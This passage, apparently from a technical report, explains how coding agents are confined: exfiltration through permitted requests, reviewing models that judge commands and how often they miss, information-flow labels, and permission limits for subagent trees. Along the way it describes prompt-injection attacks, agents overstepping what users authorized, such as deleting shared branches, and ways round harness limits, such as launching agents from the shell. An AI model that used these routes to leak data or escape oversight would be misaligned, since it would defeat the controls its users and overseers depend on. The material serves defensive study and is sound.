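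Signed commits are another difficulty. Many companies require a cryptographic signature on each code change, and signing normally takes a long-lived key. Akamatsu suggests creating the commit through GitHub's interface, which signs it automatically, or leaving commits to a separate process outside the agent. Docker can instead forward signing requests to a program on the user's machine, so software in the sandbox can obtain a signature without being able to copy the key.

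### The confinement problem

Long before coding agents existed, *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) examined how far one can prevent a program from leaking the data it works on. In its example, a customer gives private data to a service that someone else wrote, and wants the service to do its work without passing the data to the service's owner. If the service does the work badly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence, but if it leaks the data, the customer will generally notice nothing.

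Lampson divided the possible leaks into three groups. Some use storage, such as a file that the service writes and its owner reads later. Others use legitimate channels, which have a proper purpose but can carry extra information. In Lampson's example, the owner has to receive a copy of the bill, and the service could encode data in the amounts. The rest use covert channels, which nobody designed for communication. A service could vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program could read the message from the changes in speed.

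A program can't leak information if it is never allowed to call another program, but Lampson judged this rule "quite impractical". A workable rule is to confine any untrusted program that a confined program calls. Sandboxes follow this rule when they apply the same limits to child processes. For the remaining channels, Lampson proposed letting the customer decide what goes into them, or accepting some leakage and limiting how much information the channels can carry.

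An outbound proxy does the second of these. Permitted requests to permitted hosts are legitimate channels, much like the bill, and an agent can convey information through its choice of requests even if each one is harmless. If it chooses freely among *N* permitted addresses, then *n* requests can carry at most

*n* × log₂ *N* bits.

With 1,024 permitted pages, each request can carry 10 bits. A 40-character access key contains about 240 bits, so 24 requests could convey it to someone with access to the network or the site's records. A 10-megabyte customer database, or 80 million bits, would take 8 million requests. These figures leave out the timing of requests, which could convey a little more.

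The comparison suggests that limits on methods, paths and the number of requests can make it impractical to steal a large database, but protect a short secret poorly. The dependable way to protect a short secret is to keep it out of the sandbox, as the placeholder systems do. Blocking the network after the agent has read private data would also help, but the harness would have to track what the agent had read.

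Covert channels are less of a worry for most developers, because an attacker needs some way to observe them. Closing them also hurts performance. In 1975, Steven Lipner replied to Lampson that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seemed to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty", according to lecture slides from Portland State University (2007). Lipner's optimism about legitimate channels doesn't apply well to agents, because their permitted requests vary far more than a bill does. Anthropic tells its users that any sandbox with outbound access can still leak whatever the agent can read.

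### Working with a closed network

A closed network avoids nearly all of this, and some products use one by default. When OpenAI added internet access to Codex cloud in June 2025, it left it off by default, a choice Willison called sensible. GitHub's coding agent starts with a firewall and a recommended allowlist, and GitHub cites the risk of leaked code as the reason.

Codex cloud allows package installation by splitting each task into a setup phase and an agent phase. During setup, scripts can use the internet and any secrets they need, for example to download private libraries. Before the agent starts, the system removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off internet access. Setup is still exposed, because a malicious package that runs its own code during installation, as the npm worm did, would have access to both the internet and the secrets.

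The split also depends on somebody knowing in advance what the agent will need. An agent that discovers midway through a task that it lacks a library can only stop, report the problem, or write its own replacement. Allowlists reduce this problem, but OpenAI warns that finding the right domains may take some trial and error. In *Codex with ‘unrestricted internet access’ are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, a user on OpenAI's forum complains that the agent could reach only common package sites even with full access selected, and that every request to the user's own domains failed. One complaint isn't enough to establish how often this happened, but it is normal to want a coding agent to reach a company's own test server.

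Documentation is easier to provide safely, because the agent only has to read it. By default, Codex's search tool takes results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of visiting live pages. OpenAI presents this as a way to reduce prompt injection, but still warns users to treat the results as untrusted. The index should also reduce leaks, since the agent's request doesn't reach the website's owner, but it may hold outdated copies of recently changed pages. A company can copy its own documentation into the project, where the agent can read it without a network connection.

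A company can run a mirror, its own copy of a public package collection, and make it the only host that the agent may contact. If the mirror accepts downloads but not uploads, the agent can install the packages it needs without access to the public site's other functions. Some mirrors save storage by fetching a package from the public site only when someone first requests it. The names of requested packages then leave the company, so a mirror with a fixed collection is safer for very sensitive work.

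A mirror copies infected releases as well as clean ones, so it doesn't make packages trustworthy. The company can delay new releases on the mirror by several days, which gives others time to discover an infection. This also delays security fixes, so someone has to be able to let urgent ones through.

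## 2026: judging a command by its context

Command lists, sandboxes and network rules mostly treat a command the same way whenever an agent requests it. But the same request to a permitted host can be a harmless download in one session and a leak in another, depending on what the agent has just read. In 2026, developers tried two ways of taking the rest of the session into account. A reviewing model compares the proposed command with what the user asked for. Information-flow control labels data and uses the labels to decide what a command may write or send.

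### What the reviewing models see and do

Claude Code's reviewing model is part of its auto mode. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Runs without a person at the keyboard still started in manual mode.

The user's deny and ask rules apply before the model's review. Allow rules do too, except those for programs that can run arbitrary code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only tools and edits to project files also go ahead without review. Most other actions, including shell commands that no narrow rule allows, go to the reviewing model.

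The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own command. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because they might contain a prompt injection. The model is instructed to work out what the command would really do, check that against more than twenty block rules and a few exceptions, and then decide whether the user authorized it. By default, it treats only the current repository as trusted, but companies can add their own repositories, storage and domains.

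The model first makes a quick decision to allow or block the command, erring toward blocking. If the decision is to block, the model evaluates the same material again, this time reasoning in writing, and the second decision is final.

One case in Anthropic's incident log began when a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern and tried to delete them. Auto mode should block this, because the request was vague, deleting branches is destructive, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The same command would have been fine if the user had named those branches.

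After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than bypass the block. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the harness prompts the user, or ends the run if no user is available.

OpenAI released its version for Codex, called auto-review, in April 2026. It reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox's limits. The reviewer checked the other 720, each of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval. It approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

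The reviewer is a second Codex agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it typically receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the results of earlier commands, and it can run read-only checks. It can therefore find out who owns a job the agent is trying to cancel, but an attacker's text can also reach it. After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to try to get the same result another way. It ends the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

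### Error rates and what they imply

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. In a set of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized while trying to help. It also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data.

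The 17 percent miss rate is the most realistic measure of danger but also the least precise, because it rests on about nine misses in a sample of 52. That is compatible with a true rate of about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it took a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

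At about ten commands per prompt, the average in BeyondTrust's count, and with independent errors, the share of prompts that meet at least one wrong block is

1 − 0.996¹⁰ ≈ 0.039,

or about 4 percent. The quick check alone wrongly blocks 8.5 percent of harmless actions, which would affect about 59 percent of prompts. The slower check makes the system usable, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The quick check alone missed only 6.6 percent of the overeager actions.

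Errors probably aren't independent. A model that doesn't recognize a company's storage server will tend to block every upload to it, so the wrong blocks would cluster in fewer prompts. If all ten commands in a prompt were always blocked together, only 0.4 percent of prompts would be affected. Longer tasks are affected more often. If errors were independent, about a third of prompts that lead to 100 commands would include at least one wrong block.

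Of 100 overeager actions, about 17 would pass. That doesn't give the number of incidents, because it leaves out how often agents attempt such actions. If agents run *N* commands, a share *q* of them is overeager and the reviewer misses a share *m* of those, then the expected number of misses is

*N* × *q* × *m*.

If one in 10,000 of BeyondTrust's 1.28 million commands were overeager, there would be 128 overeager commands and about 22 misses. If one in a million were, there would most likely be no misses. Anthropic's 52 cases can't be used to estimate *q*, the share of commands that are overeager, because Anthropic selected them for being overeager.

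An agent may also try again after a refusal. With three independent attempts, at least one would pass about 43 percent of the time, which is a good reason to stop an agent after repeated refusals. But some missed actions do no harm, because a sandbox blocks them or the user can undo them.

### Newer figures from the companies

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison of auto mode with human approval. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so real developers may be more careful, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap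 between the testers and auto mode. The 89 percent isn't evidence that auto mode improved on its earlier 83 percent, since obviously dangerous commands should be easier to catch than overeager ones.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewing model more context, such as whether a repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent, and some of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

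Trębacz and colleagues report that auto-review refused 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions. It also refused 99.3 percent of prompt injections that tried to run outside code or send data out, but the rate fell to 90.2 percent when the test set also included destructive deletions and data tampering. The researchers consider many of the additional misses too minor to block. Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of real requests to leave the sandbox, which shows that it seldom interrupts work, but not that everything it approved was safe.

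Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. Little of that difference is due to the reviewers, since only 0.09 percent succeeded against the Claude models without one. Auto-review made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, against which 19.03 percent succeeded without a reviewer or sandbox. OpenAI has updated auto-review since the test.

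### When the request leaves out the limits

Independent testing has found much higher error rates on ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 operations tasks, such as cleaning up old files, with deliberately unclear targets or limits. The reviewing model missed 70.3 percent of the out-of-scope actions it checked and blocked 31.9 percent of the acceptable ones. The overall miss rate was higher, at 81.0 percent, because agents also made changes by editing project files, which auto mode doesn't review.

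In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by running the same 128 tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. Of the 143 actions that exceeded what was permitted, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of earlier commands.

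The researchers then added to each request a sentence naming the permitted environment and owner and the relevant part of the project, and had each product judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed, before and after | Authorized actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

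When the agents had the sentence from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model brought no such improvement. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than those a user would normally write. It is still fair to criticize the reviewers for the first set of figures, because a careful person who didn't know whose files to delete would have asked.

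Some of the remaining errors came from missing facts. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in an earlier command's output. In a common test with several models, reviewers given the added sentence missed 60 percent of wrong cancellations without the outputs and 4 percent with them. Anthropic's decision to hide outputs from its model therefore has a real drawback, which Anthropic accepts in order to resist prompt injection. Anthropic also says that its model caught fewer overeager actions when it could read the agent's messages and the outputs.

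Codex's reviewer had access to the outputs but sometimes approved unauthorized actions because it rated their risk as low enough. In one run, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them.

### Running the command before judging it

Even a complete request doesn't show what a project's own scripts will do, so a command like `npm test` is still hard to judge. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in a container without network access and records what it does. A reviewing model reads a short report of the effects, and Caper then keeps or undoes the changes. Of 102 tasks with damage hidden inside a tool, 7.8 percent ended in harm with Caper and 62.7 percent with auto mode. Caper blocked 1.0 percent of harmless tasks with identical commands, while the same reviewer without the report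 blocked 61.8 percent. On a broader set of tasks the difference was smaller, with harm in 6.7 percent of tasks under Caper, 14.8 percent under auto mode and 19.7 percent with no approval. These tests used other companies' models as both the agent and auto mode's reviewer, so the results reflect the design of auto mode more than Anthropic's product.

Caper can't undo an upload, so it has to keep the network closed or tightly controlled during the trial run. The reviewing model can also misread the report.

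### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control also observes what a command does, but it uses fixed rules to make the decision. Each piece of data has a label that restricts its use, and anything made from the data inherits the restrictions. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, November 2026) applied the idea to a shell for agents, in work done mostly at Microsoft.

A label in Flowsh has two parts. One lists who may read the data. The other marks the data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have influenced it. A company's design document might be private and trusted, while a page from an unknown website is public and untrusted.

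When a command combines data, the stricter restrictions apply. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either file is untrusted, so is the summary. With ⊔ standing for this combination, the label of the shell during a command is, slightly simplified,

label of the conversation ⊔ labels of the files opened ⊔ labels of the hosts contacted.

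Flowsh finds these inputs by running the command in a sandbox instead of inferring them from the command's text. A monitor in the kernel records every file that the command or its child processes open, and an outbound proxy records every host they contact. The label becomes stricter as the command reads more. When the command ends, Flowsh applies the final label to the output and any files the command changed. It stores labels with the files, so they still apply in later sessions.

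The proxy checks each request before forwarding it. In the researchers' tests, a request could leave if everything that influenced it was trusted, or if the destination was allowed to read the data. Like Sandlock, Flowsh can hold file changes in a separate layer. When the command ends, Flowsh applies the changes if its rules permit. Otherwise it asks the user to accept or reject them all together. Its rules can stop a command with an untrusted label from changing sensitive files, such as the scripts that Git runs automatically.

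### From a private file to an attempted upload

Kim and colleagues use the example of a user who asks an agent to find related work and compare it with a private project. One possible order of events shows how the label changes:

1. The agent reads the project's design document, which is trusted but which only the user may read. The conversation is now private and trusted.
2. The agent downloads a paper from an unfamiliar website. Flowsh allows the request because everything so far is trusted. The paper isn't, so the conversation becomes private and untrusted.
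3. Hidden text in the paper tells the agent to run a program that uploads the design document, and the agent obeys. The proxy sees an untrusted label and a server that isn't among the document's permitted readers. It refuses the request, and nothing leaves the machine.
4. Flowsh reports the blocked server to the agent. If the agent wants to try again, the user must first approve sending this data there.

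Copying the document to another file wouldn't help the attacker, because the copy inherits the label. If the agent had read only public data, Flowsh would have allowed a request to the same server.

The rule also blocks harmless requests. After the second step, the agent can't use the shell to fetch another paper from a public site without approval, because the web address in the request could contain private text.

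### Attacks stopped and work lost

The researchers tested Flowsh on 17 office tasks, such as arranging a meeting from emails, and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. GPT-6.2 Sol attempted each task three times. The researchers also built 19 attacks into the office tasks and assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes after reading the malicious text. The attack results therefore don't depend on how well the model resists prompt injection.

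With nobody available to approve anything, Flowsh and three ordinary sandboxes had these results:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Office tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Sandbox based on Claude Code's settings | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Flowsh | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |
| Very strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |

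Flowsh stopped every attack and completed far more work than the very strict sandbox, but the sandbox based on Claude Code's settings completed more office tasks than Flowsh and let through only three attacks. Flowsh failed mostly on tasks that needed both private and untrusted data, completing 6 of those 27 runs, compared with all 18 runs that used only trusted data.

Approvals recovered much of the lost work. With an approver who never made a mistake, Flowsh completed 88.2 percent of office tasks, with 1.2 approval questions per completed task. The allow-everything sandbox completed 96.1 percent but needed 6.7 questions per completed task, because every action it couldn't guarantee was safe required one. In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first question was about the attack. A real person would sometimes give the wrong answer, and the researchers didn't test whether asking fewer questions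 with more information leads to better answers.

A shell call took 0.4 to 1 second with Flowsh and less than 0.1 second in the plain sandbox. Whole tasks took 17 to 34 percent longer and used 17 to 55 percent more tokens. Flowsh also ends all of a command's processes when the command finishes, so an agent can't leave a test server running. With the ideal approver, 21 Terminal-Bench runs failed for this reason.

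### How the two approaches compare

Flowsh can guarantee that data won't flow against its rules if the labels are right and the sandbox, monitor and proxy work. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems like auto-review ever to offer such certainty. But the guarantee only covers where data goes, so Flowsh's rules would normally allow an overeager agent to delete the wrong files in a session with only trusted data. A reviewing model might detect that the user didn't ask for the deletion.

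A reviewing model's false alarms are hard to predict and become common when requests are vague. Flowsh's false alarms are predictable because they come from mixing private and untrusted data, but they recur in every task that needs both. Flowsh also treats everything a command sends as influenced by everything it reads, which is often untrue.

Kim and colleagues chose file labels to suit each office task, but a company would have to do the work of labeling its own documents and websites or rely on defaults. In the researchers' example settings, unlabeled files are untrusted and readable only by the user, which is cautious but leads to more questions. Flowsh also gives each host a single label, so it treats a colleague's code and a stranger's comment on GitHub as equally trustworthy. An administrator using auto mode mainly has to describe what the company trusts, and the model decides cases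 the description doesn't cover.

Both approaches have trouble when the user's own request is harmful, as in Anthropic's pasted-prompt exercise. Anthropic has since classed sending secrets or code to outside parties as something auto mode is designed never to approve. A user who insists has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The model still has to recognize when a command would send secrets or code to an outside party.

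With Flowsh, the outcome would depend on the credentials file's label. If the file had no label, Flowsh's example settings would treat it as untrusted and block the upload until the user approved it. If someone had labeled the file as private but trusted, Flowsh would treat the upload as something the user wanted and allow it. Administrators can remove that exception. *Tether* (2026), a similar system, has an example policy that permits uploads only of public files, no matter who requests them. Users must then answer a question or change a label each time they want to send a private file.

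## 2026: agents that start other agents

An agent can pass part of its task to a second agent, which reads files, runs commands and may start a third. The first agent and its descendants form an agent tree. A sandbox, a reviewing model or a data label protects the user only if it covers every agent in the tree.

### Two ways to start an agent

An agent usually starts another agent through a tool in the harness. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that in Claude Code, the model calls the Agent tool with a description of the task, and the harness creates the subagent. The harness also runs the subagent's loop, so it can block the subagent's creation, choose its tools, and check each of its commands against the session's rules. Users can deny the Agent tool or block only particular types of subagent.

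An agent can also start another one by running an agent program from the shell, as a developer would. The first harness receives only a single command. The new program has its own harness, which loads its own settings and may run in a more permissive mode. The new agent's commands don't pass through the first harness's rules, and the new agent doesn't count toward the first harness's limits on subagents. It may also be hard to tell afterwards which agent ran a command.

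Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that when an agent delegates to a more powerful one, the operating system handles this as ordinary communication between programs.

A rule that denies agent programs by name has the same gaps as a rule that denies curl. A sandbox works better because the new agent is a child process and inherits the sandbox's limits. The network limits matter most, because an agent program usually has to contact a model over the internet and can't reach it if the allowlist leaves out model providers. Claude Code's own harness runs outside the sandbox, so it doesn't need those providers on the list. The protection fails if the command runs outside the sandbox, or if the project itself uses a model service that has to be on the list.

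An attack in August 2025 was an early warning about starting agents through the shell. Someone published infected versions of Nx, a popular build tool, on npm. When a developer installed one, the malware looked for AI coding tools on the machine, started them with approvals turned off, and told them to search for files worth stealing. It then used the victims' GitHub accounts to publish what it had collected.

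Malware started the agents, rather than another agent, but this made little difference to the tools. They couldn't reliably distinguish the malware from the developer because both ran with the same access. The developer's usual approval settings didn't help, because whoever starts an agent program can normally choose its permission mode. Only limits that the caller couldn't change, such as a sandbox around the installation, would have helped.

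### What a subagent inherits

Claude Code normally starts a subagent with a fresh conversation. The subagent receives a task message written by its parent, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the repository's state, but not what the parent has read or said. A fork is a subagent that gets a copy of the parent's whole conversation and all its tools. By default, Claude can start forks without being asked. The parent doesn't have to explain the background to a fork, but any prompt injection the parent has read is copied along with the conversation.

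A Claude Code subagent can also have a memory folder that lasts across sessions. The harness adds the start of the folder's main file to the subagent's prompt, so text that an attacker got into that part of the file would reappear in later sessions.

According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, each Codex subagent runs in its own thread and inherits the current sandbox policy. It also inherits the parent's tool servers and skills unless its own file sets others. In Claude Code, a subagent's definition has no sandbox field, so the session's sandbox setting should apply to every subagent.

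OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, passes both its tool policy and its sandbox on to subagents, according to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. The parent can also require a sandbox, in which case OpenClaw refuses to start a child that would run without one. But OpenClaw adds a shared set of logins to each agent's own as a fallback, and no setting prevents an agent from using the shared ones. A subagent that only summarizes web pages could therefore use a login meant for something else.

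The products also differ in who decides to start a subagent. Claude delegates on its own when a task matches a subagent's description. OpenAI said in May 2026 that Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026) reports that even a project's instruction file can't make Codex start one when Codex is in this request-only mode. It also describes a proactive mode, released in June, in which Codex may start subagents when it determines that delegation would be useful. The parent's sandbox and the limits on the number and depth of subagents still apply in the proactive mode.

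### When the parent's mode wins

A Claude Code user can give a subagent its own permission mode, for example one that refuses any action that would otherwise need the user's approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code ignores this setting if the main conversation accepts edits automatically, uses auto mode or skips approvals, and the subagent runs in the main conversation's mode instead. Interactive sessions now start in auto mode, so a stricter setting for the subagent has no effect in the most common case.

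Codex similarly reapplies the user's sandbox and approval choices from the session when it starts a subagent, even if the subagent's file sets different defaults. A user who defines a read-only reviewer and later switches the session to full access should expect the reviewer to have full access too.

There is a reasonable case for this, since a person who has just turned off prompts probably doesn't want them back from every subagent. But the user also chose the stricter setting, and probably with more thought than they gave to a mode they switched on in the middle of a task.

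A Claude Code subagent can also have looser permissions than its parent. If the main conversation requires approval for file edits, a subagent whose definition accepts edits automatically will still make them without approval. The exception is the mode that skips all approvals, which a subagent can use only if the main conversation does. When a background subagent requests permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant also covers the main conversation.

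Restrictions on tools are firmer than permission modes, but they are easy to misread. Anthropic's documentation includes a sample "safe researcher" that may read files, search and use the shell, and says that it can't write files. It lacks the file-writing tools, but it can still write files with ordinary shell commands unless the sandbox or the command rules prevent it. Turning on a subagent's memory also gives it the tools for writing and editing files, which could surprise someone who had defined a read-only reviewer.

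For finer limits, a subagent's definition can include a hook that checks each command, for example to allow database queries but block changes. If the definition comes from a project folder that the user hasn't yet trusted, Claude Code skips the hook but still runs the subagent. It would be safer not to start the subagent. Deny rules in the user's settings avoid this problem because they apply to the main conversation and every subagent, though they have the same gaps as other command lists.

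### A formal model of the tree

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) sets out what a correct system should guarantee. In its model, an edge from *a* to *b* means that agent *a* started agent *b*. Every subagent has exactly one parent, so the agents form a tree with the first agent, *a*₀, at its root.

Each subagent *b* has a role ρ(*b*), such as retrieval or verification, and τ(ρ(*b*)) is the set of tools and services authorized for that role. The subagent's memory *m*(*b*) is everything it can use from earlier conversation or stored notes. The inheritance mode determines whether the parent passes on all of its memory, a selected part or none. The model has three invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. Cai and colleagues broke all three in OpenClaw.

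| Invariant | Condition | What happened in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Resource access | Access(*b*) ⊆ τ(ρ(*b*)) | A subagent started for unrelated work ran a planted program when told to, and set it to run again at every login. |
| Memory | *m*(*b*) contains no more than the inheritance mode permits | A subagent started to tell history jokes followed a rule about reading a certain file, which the researchers had given only to the main agent. |
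| Termination | Only *b*'s parent or *a*₀ may stop *b* | A subagent that reported Bitcoin prices stopped a sibling that was tracking them. |

The researchers ran OpenClaw with its default settings, except that they turned on command-line access. Without that access, the subagent in the first result couldn't have run the program this way. The attacks also worked with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the weakness was in the harness and not in one company's model.

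The results are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Calling the failures violations also involves some judgment. OpenClaw had no list of what each role needed, and copying the parent's whole memory is one of the modes the model allows. The researchers decided that an agent meant to tell history jokes shouldn't have received that memory, and most users would surely agree, but the harness had no way to determine this.

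Cai and colleagues found a fourth problem, which is that a subagent can act on outdated information. It starts with a snapshot of its parent's context. If the user later corrects an instruction, or the parent finds and removes a prompt injection, the subagent may continue with the old version. The researchers propose a shared log of changes that each agent would check before acting on inherited information.

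Two other open-source harnesses, Hermes and Agent Zero, did better in some respects. They give each subagent a prompt for its role instead of a copy of the parent's conversation, and their subagents couldn't stop one another in the way OpenClaw's did. However, neither enforces a list of permitted tools for each role. Cai and colleagues attribute the better results mostly to missing features and expect problems to appear as the two projects add those features.

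### Narrowing of authority

The resource invariant compares a subagent's access with its role, not with its parent's access. A parent with few permissions could therefore start a subagent in a more powerful role and ask it to do what the parent can't. To prevent this, Cai and colleagues also forbid parents, in their proposed defense, from granting any permission they don't have.

This rule is narrowing of authority. If *P*(*a*) is the set of everything agent *a* is permitted to do, then for every edge from a parent *a* to a child *b*,

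*P*(*b*) ⊆ *P*(*a*).

Because the rule applies to every parent and child in the tree, no agent can have more permissions than the first one. An attacker who takes over a parent can have it start more agents, but this only increases the number of agents the attacker controls.

Claude Code doesn't follow this rule strictly. A subagent's definition can give it a looser permission mode, as described above, or tool servers that the main conversation lacks. Anthropic recommends limiting some tool servers to subagents to keep long tool descriptions out of the main conversation. The parent decides when to start the subagent and writes its task, so a parent under an attacker's influence can use the subagent's extra access, even though that access arguably comes from the user who wrote the definition and not from the parent.

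The rule is also only a minimum, since a child agent with all of its parent's permissions satisfies it. The role-based invariant is stricter in that case, because it limits an agent that tells jokes to the permissions it needs for that. But it is harder to apply, because someone has to decide in advance which permissions each role requires.

### L3M

L3M is a harness that enforces narrowing and comes with proofs about the code that enforces it. Eisenach, George and colleagues (*L3M*, 2026) wrote it at Amazon in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Each agent has a grant, which records what the agent may do and which the agent can never write itself. The grant lists, for example, the folders the agent may change, the web hosts it may contact and whether it may start other agents.

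An agent starts a child by asking the harness for one with a particular grant. The harness looks up the parent's recorded grant and creates the child only if the request lies entirely within it. If the parent asks for a host that it can't reach itself, the harness refuses the whole request rather than trimming it, because a trimmed grant could leave the child without something its task needs. Once the child is created, the harness offers it only the tools that its grant covers.

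Budgets work in a similar way. L3M measures them in model calls, and a parent lends part of its own budget to each child. If *B* is the parent's budget, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the loans to its children and *r* is what the parent has left, then

*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ + *r* ≤ *B*.

If a parent with 100 calls lends 30 to each of two children, it has 40 left. The harness would then block it from lending 50 to a third. When a child is retired, its loan goes back to the parent's account.

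The proofs are limited in scope. One shows that a child's grant never exceeds its parent's when the child starts. Another shows that every descendant stays within the first agent's recorded grant, except for the access it receives to some of its ancestors' own Git branches and mailboxes. Without that exception, the claim is false after a single step. L3M checks later changes to a grant against the agent that issues them, which may be a grandparent, so a child could end up with more access than its parent. The proof doesn't cover new grants issued by a person, and the budget proof covers only one batch of loans.

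Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge these limits and do not claim to prove that a whole session is safe. Their proofs also assume that the compiler, the Linux kernel and several other programs work correctly. An attacker who takes over an agent can still do any damage that the agent's grant allows.

L3M also largely prevents agents from running other agents through the shell. Its ordinary shell tool has no network access, so an agent program started there couldn't reach an outside model. Only agents with a special permission can use an unsandboxed shell, which the researchers exclude from their safety argument.

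The researchers compared L3M with Claude Code on 37 terminal tasks, using the same model and allowing three attempts at each. Claude Code solved 59.5 percent with all its permission checks off. L3M solved 41.7 percent with a shell and 27.0 percent without one. The researchers had not tuned L3M, and the test compared whole harnesses, so it doesn't measure how much narrowing permissions lowers the success rate. The effect should be modest, since a parent agent without a permission to pass on couldn't have done the work itself either.

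### How fast a tree grows

Even a tree in which every agent stays within its permissions can become too large to supervise. If each agent starts *b* others and the tree extends *d* levels below the first agent, the number of agents is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ.

If each agent starts four others, down to three levels, one request produces 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 agents. At ten commands each, roughly the average per prompt in BeyondTrust's count, they would run about 850 commands. A person who spent ten seconds reviewing each command would need about 2 hours and 22 minutes. A reviewing model that wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless commands, as auto mode did in Anthropic's test, would interrupt the work about three times. Much larger groups of agents have run together, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

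Limiting depth helps most, because the last level contains 64 of the 85 agents. Without that level, 21 agents run about 210 commands. Keeping three levels but allowing only three children per agent leaves 40 agents and about 400 commands.

The products have different default limits:

| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels below the first agent | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Running at once | 20 subagents | 6 agent threads | 8 in total, and 5 active children per agent |
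| Time | No default, but users can limit a subagent's turns | 30 minutes per worker in batch jobs | None unless the user sets one |

A limit on how many agents run at once controls the load on the machine but not the total number of agents. Under OpenClaw's defaults, a tree in which every agent starts five children could reach 3,906 agents, running eight at a time. Claude Code has a limit of 20 subagents running at once, but Anthropic says it has no limit on the total number in a session. If each subagent took ten minutes, 120 could run in an hour. The number running at once can also exceed 20, because the harness doesn't check the limit when Claude resumes a finished subagent.

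A shared budget limits the total number of model calls. Suppose the first agent in L3M has 400 calls, keeps 80 and lends 80 to each of four children. Each child keeps 16 and lends 16 to each of its own four children. If each grandchild keeps four, it can lend only three to each agent on the last level, which is too few to do much. The tree can't use more than 400 calls however the agents divide them, so a parent has a reason to delegate only when the work is worth it.

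An agent needs a time limit as well as a budget. An agent waiting for a command that never finishes makes no model calls, so it can stay within its budget indefinitely. A single model call can also start a long script that runs thousands of programs. A deadline stops both, provided the harness also ends the processes the agent started.

These limits probably don't cover an agent started from the shell, because the new program begins its own session, with its own count of levels and subagents, and may bill a different account. Only limits set outside the harness would still apply, such as those of the sandbox or a spending cap set by the model provider.

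### Stopping the whole tree

When a user stops an agent, its subagents don't necessarily stop. On Unix-like systems, a process, including an agent started from the shell, can keep running after its parent exits. Flowsh avoids this by ending all of a command's processes when the command finishes. Stopping a container or virtual machine also ends every process inside it.

A harness has to keep track of the subagents it creates. In an interactive Claude Code session, a subagent doesn't finish until all the subagents it started have finished. In non-interactive runs, a setting can let nested subagents work in the background. If one of them is still running when its parent finishes, it reports to the main conversation, so the agent that wrote its task can't judge the result.

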